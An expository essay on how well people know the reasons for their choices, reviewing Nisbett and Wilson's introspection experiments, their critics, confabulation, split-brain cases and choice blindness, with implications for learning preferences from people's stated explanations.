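# How well people know the reasons for their own choices, and what their explanations reveal about their preferences

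## Reasons, causes and the reach of introspection

People can usually say why they chose as they did. Pollsters, market researchers and social scientists collect these answers as data, and so do some developers of AI systems, who train their models partly on what people say they want. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have gathered evidence that people's explanations omit some of the causes of their choices, and philosophers have argued over what that evidence means. The dispute matters in practice when the missing cause is mundane, such as tiredness or reluctance to make the effort of choosing carefully.

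Suppose a customer buys her electricity from a supplier that charges more than its rivals for the same electricity. A friend asks why she stays, and she says, "I trust them." She is sincere, and the supplier has never sent her a wrong bill. But when her contract came up for renewal a month ago, she opened a comparison website, saw a long table of unit rates, standing charges and exit fees, and closed it after a minute. She may have stayed because comparing tariffs was too much work, and she might have left if somebody had done it for her.

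Whether her answer is wrong depends on what the friend was asking for.

### Reasons and causes

In this section, a *reason* is a consideration in light of which a person made a choice, and a *cause* is anything that made a difference to the choice, whether or not the person considered it. If a customer stays with her supplier, her reason could be that it sends correct bills. The length of the tariff table could be a cause, and so could the late hour at which she opened it. Reasons are normally also causes, because a consideration that someone acts on normally makes a difference to what they do, but many causes are not reasons.

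A reason in this sense need not be a good one, or even a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he mistakenly thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is the reason he acts on, which philosophers call his "motivating" reason, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Similarly, our customer's reason could be her supplier's honesty even if the supplier were dishonest.

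The same entry describes someone who vacuums the house early in the morning. She will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may regard both facts as reasons for starting early and yet act on only one of them. So a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. The customer may trust her supplier and think that trust is a reason to stay, yet have stayed because of something else. "I trust them" could then be a false answer to the friend's question even though she does trust them.

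Effort can also be a reason. If she had looked at the table, thought "this isn't worth my evening", and stayed for that reason, she would have considered the work of comparing and could have told her friend so. The harder case is when the work stopped her without her thinking about it.

### Contents and processes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) set off the modern debate by arguing that people infer the reasons for their choices. It separated mental *contents*, such as a feeling or a thought, from mental *processes*, the steps that produce them. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know their own sensations and the focus of their attention, and that they know more than any observer about their emotions, evaluations and plans. But they doubted that people have the same access to the processes.

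People easily mistake an earlier thought for the process that led to a later one. One man, asked how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name, said he knew exactly how he had done it. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which is the same. But he could not say how his uncle's name had come to him.

The customer is in a similar position. Suppose she remembers feeling dismayed when the table loaded, and then thinking "they've always been fine". Both are contents, and she may well remember them correctly. But remembering them in the right order isn't enough for her to answer questions about the process, such as whether the dismay ended her search, or whether she would have had the comforting thought at all if the table had been three lines long.

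The line between content and process is not sharp. Sandis (2015) points out in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* that Wilson himself later called it "not very tenable". It is still good enough here for distinguishing "I felt trust" from "trust is what kept me there".

### Three routes to a true answer

Suppose now that she really did stay with the supplier because comparing the options was too much work, and that she gives this as her reason. She could have reached this true answer in at least three ways.

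One is introspection. Philosophers disagree about what it is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that nearly all of them accept. The process must yield judgements about the mind, it must be a way of learning about one's own mind only, and it must concern what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Many would add that it must be direct. A woman who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected. Because the friend asks a month after the choice, the condition about time means that the customer can at best remember what she noticed when she chose.

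She could also infer the answer from her own behaviour. The encyclopedia's example is a person who notices that she keeps driving across town for Thai food and concludes that she likes it. Our customer might notice that she has never changed her bank or her phone company either, even though she doesn't particularly trust the phone company. She might conclude that she avoids the bother of switching. A friend with the same facts could draw the same conclusion.

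The last route is general knowledge of what motivates people. Nisbett and Wilson describe a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, chose the obvious answer, and quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there, all without introspecting. The customer could likewise have read that households rarely switch because tariffs are tedious to compare, found nothing in her own case to contradict this, and offered it as her explanation.

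The explanation is worded the same and is equally true each time, so a correct answer does not prove introspection. Nisbett and Wilson therefore counted an accurate report as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than the guesses of observers who had a general description of the situation and the response. This test is an *observer comparison*. Suppose nine in ten of the customers who stay do so because comparing is a chore. A stranger who knows this, but knows nothing about the individuals, can answer "the chore" every time and be right about nine in ten. If the customers are also right about nine in ten, their accuracy is not evidence that they looked inward.

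It doesn't prove that they didn't, either, since two people can arrive at the same score by different methods. And a customer who scores higher than the stranger hasn't shown that she can observe the process. She may know something about her past that the stranger doesn't, for instance that she received two bills for the same month the last time she switched. Nisbett and Wilson allow for this. In their example, a person who knows that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers can explain his dislike of a particular stranger better than an onlooker could. His advantage comes from private knowledge of content. On their view, doing better than observers is necessary but not sufficient to show access to the process.

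### A true reason and a further cause

Sandis argues that discovering a hidden cause of a choice usually doesn't refute the person's own account of it. He calls a consideration on which someone actually acts an "agential reason", which is what *reason* means here. He accuses psychologists of confusing "the reason for her choosing it", meaning what brought the choice about, with "her reason for choosing it", meaning what she took to count in its favor. When a cow dies of BSE, he points out, the disease is the reason for its death, but nobody would call it the cow's reason for dying.

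Sandis applies this to an old piece of market research. The Color Research Institute gave housewives three boxes of detergent to try for a few weeks. The boxes differed in colour but held identical powder. The women found the powder in the yellow box too strong, complained that the one in the mostly blue box left clothes looking dirty, and praised the third. On his reading, the colour explains why they believed the third powder washed better, but their reason for buying it would be that it washed better, not the colour of its box. They were therefore right about their reason even though they were wrong about the detergent.

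In Sandis's view, packaging works by changing what people believe about the product, so the colour of the box affects the choice through the buyers' stated reason. That reason would play no part only if the box had made them buy the powder whatever they believed about its quality.

His other cases have the same structure. Professor Moody's moods affect his marking, though he thinks he goes by merit alone. On a bad day he finds a reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian, when on a better day he might have found it imaginative. His mood explains why he saw the essay as he did, but it is not the consideration on which he lowers the grade. Similarly, Frank hires Arno over Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. The belief is false and was produced by a gender bias of which Frank is unaware, but he can still know what he acted on. Sandis thinks the difference matters morally and legally,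 because Frank acted intentionally under one description and was biased under another.

If this is right, the customer's answer may still be true even if we discover that the tariff table put her off. Perhaps the prospect of an hour's arithmetic made her supplier seem more reliable than it had the day before, much as Moody's mood affected how the essay seemed. In that case, she stayed because, as she saw it, the supplier was reliable.

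Sandis states several limits to this defence. He claims only that nobody has shown people to be systematically wrong about their reasons at the moment of acting, not that they are infallible, and he accepts that they may forget or misremember their reasons afterwards. A person under hypnosis acts on no consideration, so any reason he gives is invented. Sandis suspects that people who defend an option they never picked also invent their reasons. His distinction protects only statements about reasons. If the customer adds "and the table had nothing to do with it", she is making a claim about causes, which may be false.

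### False and incomplete explanations

"I trust them" may therefore be an incomplete explanation of why she stayed, or a false one. It is true but incomplete if she thought about the supplier's record and stayed because of it, but the tariff table kept her from finding out that a cheaper company had an equally good record. If she closed the page without further thought and considered the supplier's record only when her friend asked, it is false as an account of why she stayed, even if she says it sincerely, because the record played no part in her decision.

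Every explanation leaves something out, since one can always ask how the customer came to care about correct bills. An omission matters when the missing cause would change what the listener concludes. Whether her answer is false or only incomplete matters a lot if her friend wants to know whether she is honest with herself. It hardly matters if he wants to know whether she would leave once somebody had done the comparing for her, because in both versions of the evening she might well leave, even though her answer suggests that she would stay. A true reason can therefore mislead him about her preferences as badly as an invented one.

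### The argument in five premises

The worry about learning what people want from what they say can now take the form of an argument.

1. Some causes of people's choices are closed to introspection.
2. People explain their choices anyway, and they draw the explanation from what seems plausible.
3. Resource limits, meaning bounds on the effort, attention, memory, time or energy that a person can spend on a choice, are among the closed causes.
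4. An explanation can therefore name a preference where a limit did the work.
5. Whoever learns people's preferences from their explanations will then err about what they want.

"Closed" in the first premise means only closed to introspection. The customer could still discover what the tariff table did to her by watching her own habits or reading about other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the psychological evidence can be taken to suggest that the causes of behaviour are outside the scope of introspection, in which case people who get them wrong have not introspected badly. The premise holds whether or not such mistakes count as failures of introspection.

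The second premise makes two claims, and one could accept either without the other. The first, that people answer at all, needs explaining because they could always say "I don't know". Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, proposes a motive for confabulation, which is sincerely explaining one's own choice or attitude without basing the explanation on evidence about its actual causes. In her view, people confabulate because they want to have met a rational obligation to know the reasons for which they hold their attitudes. The second claim, about plausibility, is the lesson Nisbett and Wilson drew from the man at the party.

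The third premise goes beyond their list of the causes that people overlook, which does not mention effort or fatigue but does include "nonevents". They suggest that judgements often rest on something that failed to happen, and that people seldom name it because absences do not come readily to mind. A limit on effort tends to work in this way. The customer did not read the table, find the cheaper company or compare it with her own, so there was little for her to notice or remember.

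The step to the fourth premise also requires the assumption that a preference will sound like a better explanation than a limit. The friend's question makes this more likely. Nisbett and Wilson observe that a question about an object directs attention to the object's properties and away from the circumstances. When the friend asks, "Why do you stay with them?", the wording encourages an answer about the supplier.

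The fourth premise is only that this can happen. The damage described in the fifth depends on how often it happens and on whether the listener takes the explanation at face value. A regulator who heard "I trust them" from thousands of households might decide that households value reliability above price, and so not shorten the tariff tables. An adviser with the same belief would steer our customer away from the cheaper company, which she would have chosen if she had got as far as reading about it.

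## Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people infer why they chose

The first two premises, about causes that introspection can't reach and about plausible explanations, come mainly from Nisbett and Wilson. They quote three cognitive psychologists who had already written that only the results of thinking reach consciousness. But those psychologists were extrapolating from research on perception and memory, and had no evidence about choosing a job or judging a stranger. They also couldn't explain why people have nothing to say about how they remembered a name but readily say why they like someone.

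Nisbett and Wilson argue for three conclusions:

1. People often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or choice that involved inference. Sometimes they cannot report that the stimulus existed, that they responded to it, or that any inference took place. Their accuracy is so poor that whatever introspective access they have is not enough to make their reports generally correct.
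2. When people report such effects, they may not consult a memory of what went on in their minds. They may rely instead on a theory, which they held beforehand, about what sort of thing causes what sort of response. If a stimulus seems a plausible cause, they report that it influenced them, and if it doesn't, they report that it had no influence.
3. People's reports are sometimes correct, but even then not because of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson put these successes down to "the incidentally correct employment of a priori causal theories".

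The third conclusion is the boldest, stated without "often" or "may." It needs a different kind of evidence, because mistaken reports, however many, cannot show how people arrive at correct ones.

### Causes that people left out

In the oldest experiment the paper discusses, from 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords lay around the room, and people soon found the easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord. After each solution, Maier told them to do it a different way. Once they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one of the cords swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

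When Maier asked participants how the idea had come to them, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly under a third mentioned the swinging cord, and only after persistent questioning. Even they may not have been observing their own thinking. Maier had also found that a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, helped nobody. Yet everyone who saw this useless hint before the real one said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had played no part.

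In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people took a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. Some first took a placebo pill, which the experimenters said would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, the usual symptoms of a shock. Nisbett and Schachter expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and so find the shocks more bearable. They did take four times as much current as the people who could blame only the shocks. But when an interviewer asked why they had taken so much, a typical answer was that the person had built radios at 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to electric shocks. Only 3 of 12 reported blaming the pill. When the interviewer then explained the hypothesis, most found it interesting and thought that many people would probably reason that way, but that they themselves had not.

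The figure of 3 in 12 is weak evidence. Nisbett and Wilson took it from unpublished interviews. A commenter on *The limits of introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked up the 1966 article and found nothing in it about what the subjects thought of the pill.

Storms and Nisbett used the same idea on insomniacs in 1970. They told one group that a placebo would make them alert and speed up their hearts, and told another that it would relax them. They expected the first group to sleep better, because they could blame their restlessness on the pill instead of on their worries. They expected the second to sleep worse, because people who were still restless after a relaxing pill would conclude that they must be very worried. The first group reported falling asleep 28% quicker than before, and the second reported taking 42% longer. When Storms and Nisbett asked why, people mentioned an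 exam that had gone well, or a quarrel with a roommate that was easing. Almost all of them insisted that they forgot about the pill as soon as they had taken it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that even if the psychologists' theory of what the pills did was wrong, and people were right not to recognise it, something about the pills changed people's behaviour and people did not mention the pills. This argument works only if the pills did change their behaviour. Kellogg and Baron repeated the insomnia experiment in 1975 and reported the opposite result. If the original difference was a fluke, the insomniacs who said that the pill had nothing to do with their sleep were correct.

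People can also fail to notice that their opinions have changed. In a case that Nisbett and Wilson call "truly stunning", Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three, and added a fourth student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued the opposite side. Most of those who had favoured busing ended up against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, reminding them that the researchers still had the original answers and would check. On average, the students who had favoured busing recalled having opposed it. No student said that the discussion had changed their position.

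Nisbett and Wilson worried that sham pills and planted students might mislead people in ways that daily life does not, so they ran a series of small studies with little deception. In one, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and later answered requests such as "name a detergent". The pair "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as the reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

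Many of the students may have been right about their reasons. If 10% of students name the target without a prompt and 20% name it with one, then about half of the prompted students who named it would have done so anyway. Their mother's use of the detergent could fully explain their answer. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their stimuli may often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, and that people may often have been correct in saying that something else mattered more.

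When the psychologists asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these students do not seem to have known more than the others about what had influenced them. For some words, nobody reported an influence, while for others, up to 2.4 times as many people reported an influence as had actually been influenced.

### Causes that people added

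If people judge by plausibility, they should also name plausible causes that had no effect, and Nisbett and Wilson found that they do. The researchers gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby in the bath. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have increased the impact too.

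This result can't be explained by the description moving some readers and putting others off, with the two effects cancelling out in the average. If the description had really increased the impact for 86% of its readers, the average should have risen.

In another study, students watched a documentary while somebody ran a power saw in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Other students watched the film out of focus, which also had no detectable effect, and only 27% said it had lowered a rating. Nisbett and Wilson call this second result their only demonstration of reasonably good accuracy.

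The film study may also have a more ordinary explanation. The experimenter apologised for the poor conditions and then asked the students whether these had affected their ratings, and a polite student might well say yes. Psychologists call such hints about the expected answer "demand characteristics". Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, conclude that an analysis of demand characteristics invalidates Nisbett and Wilson's data. Nisbett and Wilson concede that such hints could have contributed to the results where the stimulus had no effect. The objection is weaker for Maier's experiment, where people had no obvious reason to think that he would prefer the useless hint as an answer.

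### What the stockings show

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to manipulate the smell of some clothes. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Position also affected choices, though more weakly, when 378 people judged four different nightgowns.

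Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. People gave ordinary reasons for liking stockings, such as the knit, sheerness or weave. When the interviewer asked whether position might have influenced them, virtually all denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misheard or the interviewer was mad.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, think that the shoppers were right. They take up an argument that Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, made in reply to the original paper. People tend to inspect a row of goods from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in 1978 that these shoppers did so. If each shopper preferred a new pair whenever it was no worse than the last, she would end up choosing the pair on the right, because the pairs were identical. She would have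 been comparing quality throughout, and position would have mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

Newell and Shanks distinguish *proximal* causes, which trigger a decision at the moment of choice, from *distal* causes, which come earlier. Someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, without knowing that she believes this because of what her mother told her as a child. Newell and Shanks do not count what her mother said as an unconscious influence on her decision, because she knows the belief she acted on.

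This is much like Sandis's defence of the women who preferred one box of detergent, but neither justifies the shopper's denial that position made a difference. If someone had reversed the row before she arrived, she would probably have chosen a different pair. A manufacturer who believed her praise of the knit would learn nothing about which knit she likes, because all four pairs were the same.

The rule is also only a conjecture. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that people might have a habit of "shopping around" before choosing. But they did not ask the shoppers whether they had compared each pair with the last, so we don't know whether the shoppers could have reported doing so.

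*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, defends introspection by narrowing its task. It argues that sceptics confuse the decision process, which a person can introspect, with the psychological causes of that process, which introspection isn't meant to reveal. They also confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. On this view, a shopper could introspect the process of comparing one pair with the next as it happened, but not why the comparison came out as it did. If she was asked after she had chosen, she would be looking back rather than introspecting.

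This may answer the criticism of introspection, but friends usually ask about a choice after it has been made, and they often want to know what caused it. The chooser's answer is then only as accurate as her reasoning and memory.

In *Degraded conditions*, a commentary on Newell and Shanks, Antony (2014) asks why the shoppers did not report the rule if they were following one. She hypothesizes that they had no good basis for preferring any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. She calls the experiment "a virtual invitation to confabulation" and compares it to testing colour vision in low light and concluding that people are terrible at judging colours. Introspection might be highly reliable when people have a reason to find, and they might resort to theories only when they find none.

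Antony admits that this would be hard to test. A researcher would need to find someone who has a reason and know what that reason was. It is far easier to design an experiment in which people have to be wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* by covertly switching the face that a person had chosen.

Antony is right that a study of four identical pairs of stockings can't show how well people explain a choice between a good pair and a bad one. But her hypothesis also means that people don't notice when introspection has failed to find a reason. The shoppers talked about quality as if they had found one, and a listener could not have told from their answers that they hadn't. Antony also counts as degraded the "hard cases", in which there may be reasons on either side but they do not settle the matter, and the "marginal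 cases", in which non-rational factors such as emotions play a part. A great many ordinary choices are hard or marginal, so if introspection is reliable only outside them, it will often fail.

### Why observers matter to the argument

Even if people were wrong in all these experiments, they might still have been introspecting, but badly. To show that they were inferring, Nisbett and Wilson need evidence about where the answers came from, so they turn to observers.

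Latané and Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. They asked their subjects in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the subjects always said no. When they described the experiments to people who had not taken part, these people made the same mistake and said that the presence of others would make no difference. They could not have reached this answer by introspection, since they had not been in the situation.

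Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this directly. They asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre, and varied five details independently. Four were whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether they told the reader that she would meet the applicant. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then estimated how each detail had influenced each rating. Nisbett and Bellows could work out each detail's actual average effect by comparing the ratings with and without it.

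The observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was quite attractive. Nisbett and Bellows then calculated correlations, which are 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports with observers' predictions | Readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
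| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were almost perfectly accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. It is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence, so a reader can say that the grades raised her rating without examining her own thinking. On the other three judgements, the readers' accuracy was close to zero, and the observers did no better.

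The .89 correlation for liking is the best evidence that people infer their reasons. The readers were wrong about what had made them like the applicant, and they made much the same mistakes as people who had never read about her. Two students can reach the same correct answers independently, but the same mistakes on both exam papers suggest a common source. Nisbett and Wilson think the source here is a shared set of theories about why people like each other.

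Nisbett and Wilson explain the accuracy of experts similarly. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, with some accuracy, how much weight they give to different pieces of information, but they point out that training taught these experts what weight to give. To find out whether a stockbroker knows more than his training taught him, one could ask him for his weights before he has seen any cases, or ask him what weights a colleague uses. If those answers predict his decisions as well as the weights he reports after making them, his reports are no evidence of introspection.

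### Objections to the observer comparison

Each correlation in the table is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each detail that Nisbett and Bellows varied. With so few pairs, a correlation must reach about .88 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The low figures for liking, sympathy and flexibility are therefore compatible with a fair amount of real accuracy.

Relying on averages can also hide what individual readers know about themselves. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody knows what influenced any particular reader. Suppose that half the readers found the spilled coffee endearing, half found it irritating, and all of them reported their reactions correctly. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be near zero. An observer who guessed that coffee makes no difference would match both averages, so the comparison would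 not show that the readers knew their own reactions.

Smith and Miller reanalysed the experiment and concluded that it contains clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes. They also say that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. If their reanalysis is right, the most important experiment for the claim that people infer why they chose is evidence against that claim.

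Their other objections concern the argument itself. They complain that Nisbett and Wilson never define the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that they define causality in a way that denies people access to it. In the shock experiment, for example, the pill counts as a cause because people who took it tolerated more current, on average, than people who could blame only the shocks. But each person was in only one of the groups. To report the pill's effect on him, a man who took it would have had to know how much current he would have tolerated without it, and he could not have learned that by introspection.

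This is a good reason not to blame introspection for the mistake, but it is a weaker defence of the man's explanation, because he could have said that he didn't know. Some people in the experiment did say so at first, then offered their radio-building as a possible explanation.

Smith and Miller also, understandably, call Nisbett and Wilson's position unfalsifiable. If people's reports are no better than observers' guesses, Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people are using common theories, and if the reports are better, they can say that people have private knowledge of other things, such as their own past reactions. But the proposed tests on stockbrokers could produce strong evidence against their position, if a broker's reports predicted his decisions better than anything he had said beforehand or anything he said about his neighbour.

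Later research has gone against the claim that people are no more accurate than observers. Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people predicted or explained their own responses better than observers did. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report that people were often highly accurate about how they had chosen. These findings leave little support for the third conclusion as a general claim. People may sometimes be right only because they have the right theory, as they probably were about grades and intelligence, but there is no good reason to think this is always so.

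### What people noticed and when someone asked

Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they have it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave the most detailed answer. They assume that people can report what they "heeded", meaning what they attended to and so held in short-term memory. If someone thinks aloud while solving a problem, she puts into words what she is already attending to, and her report can be a good record of it. If the experimenter asks her later, she has to retrieve it from memory and will have forgotten some of it. If he asks about something she never attended to, she can't remember it and has to infer an answer.

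The wording of the question also matters. After a long series of trials, experimenters often ask questions like "How did you do these tasks?", and people may piece together a general account from the few episodes they can recall. Ericsson and Simon prefer to ask for specific memories, and they treat specific answers as better evidence. A person who has solved a puzzle may be guessing if she merely agrees that she used subgoals. But if she immediately names a relevant subgoal that fits the other evidence about how she solved the puzzle, it is much more likely that she remembers using it.

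This accounts for many of the failures. The people who received shocks said they had been too worried about the shocks to think about the pill. The shoppers presumably attended to the stockings and not to their order. The readers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment must have noticed the spilled coffee, but Nisbett and Bellows asked them how much it had changed their liking for the applicant, which people do not normally attend to when they read about someone.

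Ericsson and Simon agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people asked afterwards about their motives were no better than observers at identifying what had determined their behaviour, and that people's reasons may often be unavailable to them. Nisbett and Wilson in turn accept that people know what they are attending to. The two pairs differ over what follows for verbal reports in general. On Ericsson and Simon's account, people should explain a choice well if it consists of steps they attended to, and badly otherwise. The electricity customer could probably have told a friend sitting next to her that the table was endless and that she was giving up. When asked a general question a month later about why she stays, she has much less information to draw on.

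Newell and Shanks propose similar standards. A test of people's awareness should cover information that was relevant to the decision and be given as soon as possible. It should also provide enough cues for people to retrieve what they know, and keep irrelevant factors, such as the wish to please the experimenter, from affecting their answers. Newell and Shanks applied these standards to research on judgements that combine several pieces of information, where psychologists had long believed that people have little idea how they weigh the evidence. Researchers in this field infer an attribute weight, meaning how much a feature counts in a choice, from a series of a person's judgements and compare it with the weight the person states.

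For 13 professional stockbrokers selecting stocks, the two sets of weights correlated at only .34. But the researchers had asked the brokers to state their weights afterwards. Lagnado and colleagues (2006) instead asked people, at every prediction, how much they had relied on each cue, and these ratings agreed closely with the weights the researchers inferred from the predictions. Giving the ratings did not change how accurate people's predictions were, which suggests that it did not change how they made them.

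Another way to find out what people know is to test what they recognize. Harries and colleagues (2000) had doctors decide whether to prescribe a drug for 130 hypothetical patients, and worked out how much weight each doctor gave to 13 factors, such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later they showed each doctor 12 bar charts of such weights, one of which was the doctor's own, and asked for the three that looked most like theirs. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Their medical training can hardly explain this, because the other 11 charts also belonged to doctors. They must have known something about how they differed from their colleagues, though they may have learned it by watching themselves at work.

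About half of the doctors failed the recognition test, however. In two earlier studies that used the same kind of test, people did well at picking out their own weights, but the weights they stated predicted their judgements less well than the inferred weights in almost every case. People evidently knew more than the old tests had suggested, but failed to put all of it into words.

Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. This challenges Nisbett and Wilson less than it seems to, because Newell and Shanks exclude distal causes from the start. A person may be fully conscious, in their sense, of what she is acting on and still not know what led her to it. The length of a tariff table could be one such distal cause.

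### How often people miss a cause

Nisbett and Wilson first concluded that people "often" cannot report accurately. Their experiments can't support "often", because they tested only a handful of contrived situations. They acknowledge that they chose these largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Most of the stimuli they expected to have an effect had none, and many they expected to have no effect had one. They therefore predicted the effects no better than their subjects reported them, but this doesn't make the situations a representative sample of everyday choices.

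Nisbett and Wilson also say when people should be right about their reasons. If a stranger hits someone, the victim will know why he dislikes the stranger. The cause is obvious, it is a plausible reason for dislike, and there is no other plausible cause. Many everyday choices may be like this, such as not ordering the fish because it made one ill last time, but nobody in this debate has counted them.

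Maier's solvers and the shoppers are still good evidence that sincere people can overlook a cause of their behavior and deny it when asked about it directly. That is enough to support the first premise, which is only about some causes. But it doesn't show that people are usually wrong about why they chose, so it isn't a reason to dismiss a particular explanation without other evidence about the choice.

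## Confabulation and choice blindness

Maier's solvers and the stocking shoppers overlooked a cause, but they were explaining things they had really done. Sandis argues in their defense that they knew the reason they acted on and missed only the cause behind it. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues ruled out this reply by asking people to explain choices they had not made. Someone can't know her reason for choosing a photograph she didn't choose, so if she sincerely gives one, she is confabulating.

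### What counts as confabulation

The word "confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, meaning "story". Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, compares a confabulated explanation to fiction because the relevant evidence does not support it, though the person giving it sincerely offers it as fact.

The electricity customer is lying if she knows the tariff table put her off switching but says "I trust them" so as not to look lazy. If she remembers nothing about the evening and admits it, she has only forgotten. She confabulates if she has no evidence about what kept her with the supplier but sincerely says it was trust. But if she thought about the supplier's record that evening, stayed because of it, and remembers doing so, her answer rests on evidence. It is incomplete because it leaves out the table, but it is not confabulated.

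A confabulated explanation can be true. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by missing evidence rather than falsehood, because someone without the evidence may give the right explanation by accident. Inferred explanations are not always confabulations, either. A customer who notices that she never switches anything, and concludes that she dislikes the bother of switching, has some evidence for her explanation.

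Bortolotti imagines three people who choose from identical pairs of stockings and each say they chose their pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia did see hers as the brightest and chose it for that reason, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose his because of its position and made up the explanation when asked, so he confabulated. Swati also chose hers because of its position, but she took the question as a request for a good reason to choose that pair, so she wasn't trying to report what caused her choice. Bortolotti thinks most of the real shoppers were like Roberto, but their answers alone don't show this.

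### Explanations from a divided brain

Doctors use the word "confabulation" mainly for patients with impaired memories. Bortolotti gives an example adapted from a real case. Henry, who has damage to the front of his brain, correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he thinks he married four months ago, when in fact it was thirty years ago. When someone asks how he can have four children after four months, he defends his claim by saying that he adopted them. This is also untrue, but he believes both claims.

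We can't learn much about choices from Henry's case. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found a better one in a patient they called P.S. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the nerve fibres connecting the two halves of his brain. After this operation, what a patient sees to the left of the point he is looking at reaches only the right half of his brain. What he sees to the right reaches only the left half, which usually controls speech.

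Gazzaniga and LeDoux briefly showed P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, and to a snow shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

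The researchers had shown P.S. the snow, so they knew why his left hand had chosen the shovel. The half of his brain that produced the answer had received no information about snow, but he could see his hand pointing at the shovel. He gave an explanation that fitted both the shovel and the claw instead of saying that he didn't know, and he gave no sign of guessing.

People with intact brains can also act on a trigger they have not noticed. In *Why did I do that?*, Gantman and colleagues (2017) argue that people feel the lack of an explanation for such an action mainly when it conflicts with a norm or their own standards, and that they may then settle on any plausible reason. If so, many choices go unexplained until somebody asks about them. The customer probably didn't wonder why she had stayed with her supplier until her friend brought it up.

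### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice while looking at it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had turned down.

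Participants objected at the time to only 13% of the swaps. Counting suspicions they reported afterwards, they caught no more than about a quarter. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred the face in front of them. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. *Choice blindness* is this failure to notice that the option people are asked to justify is not the one they chose.

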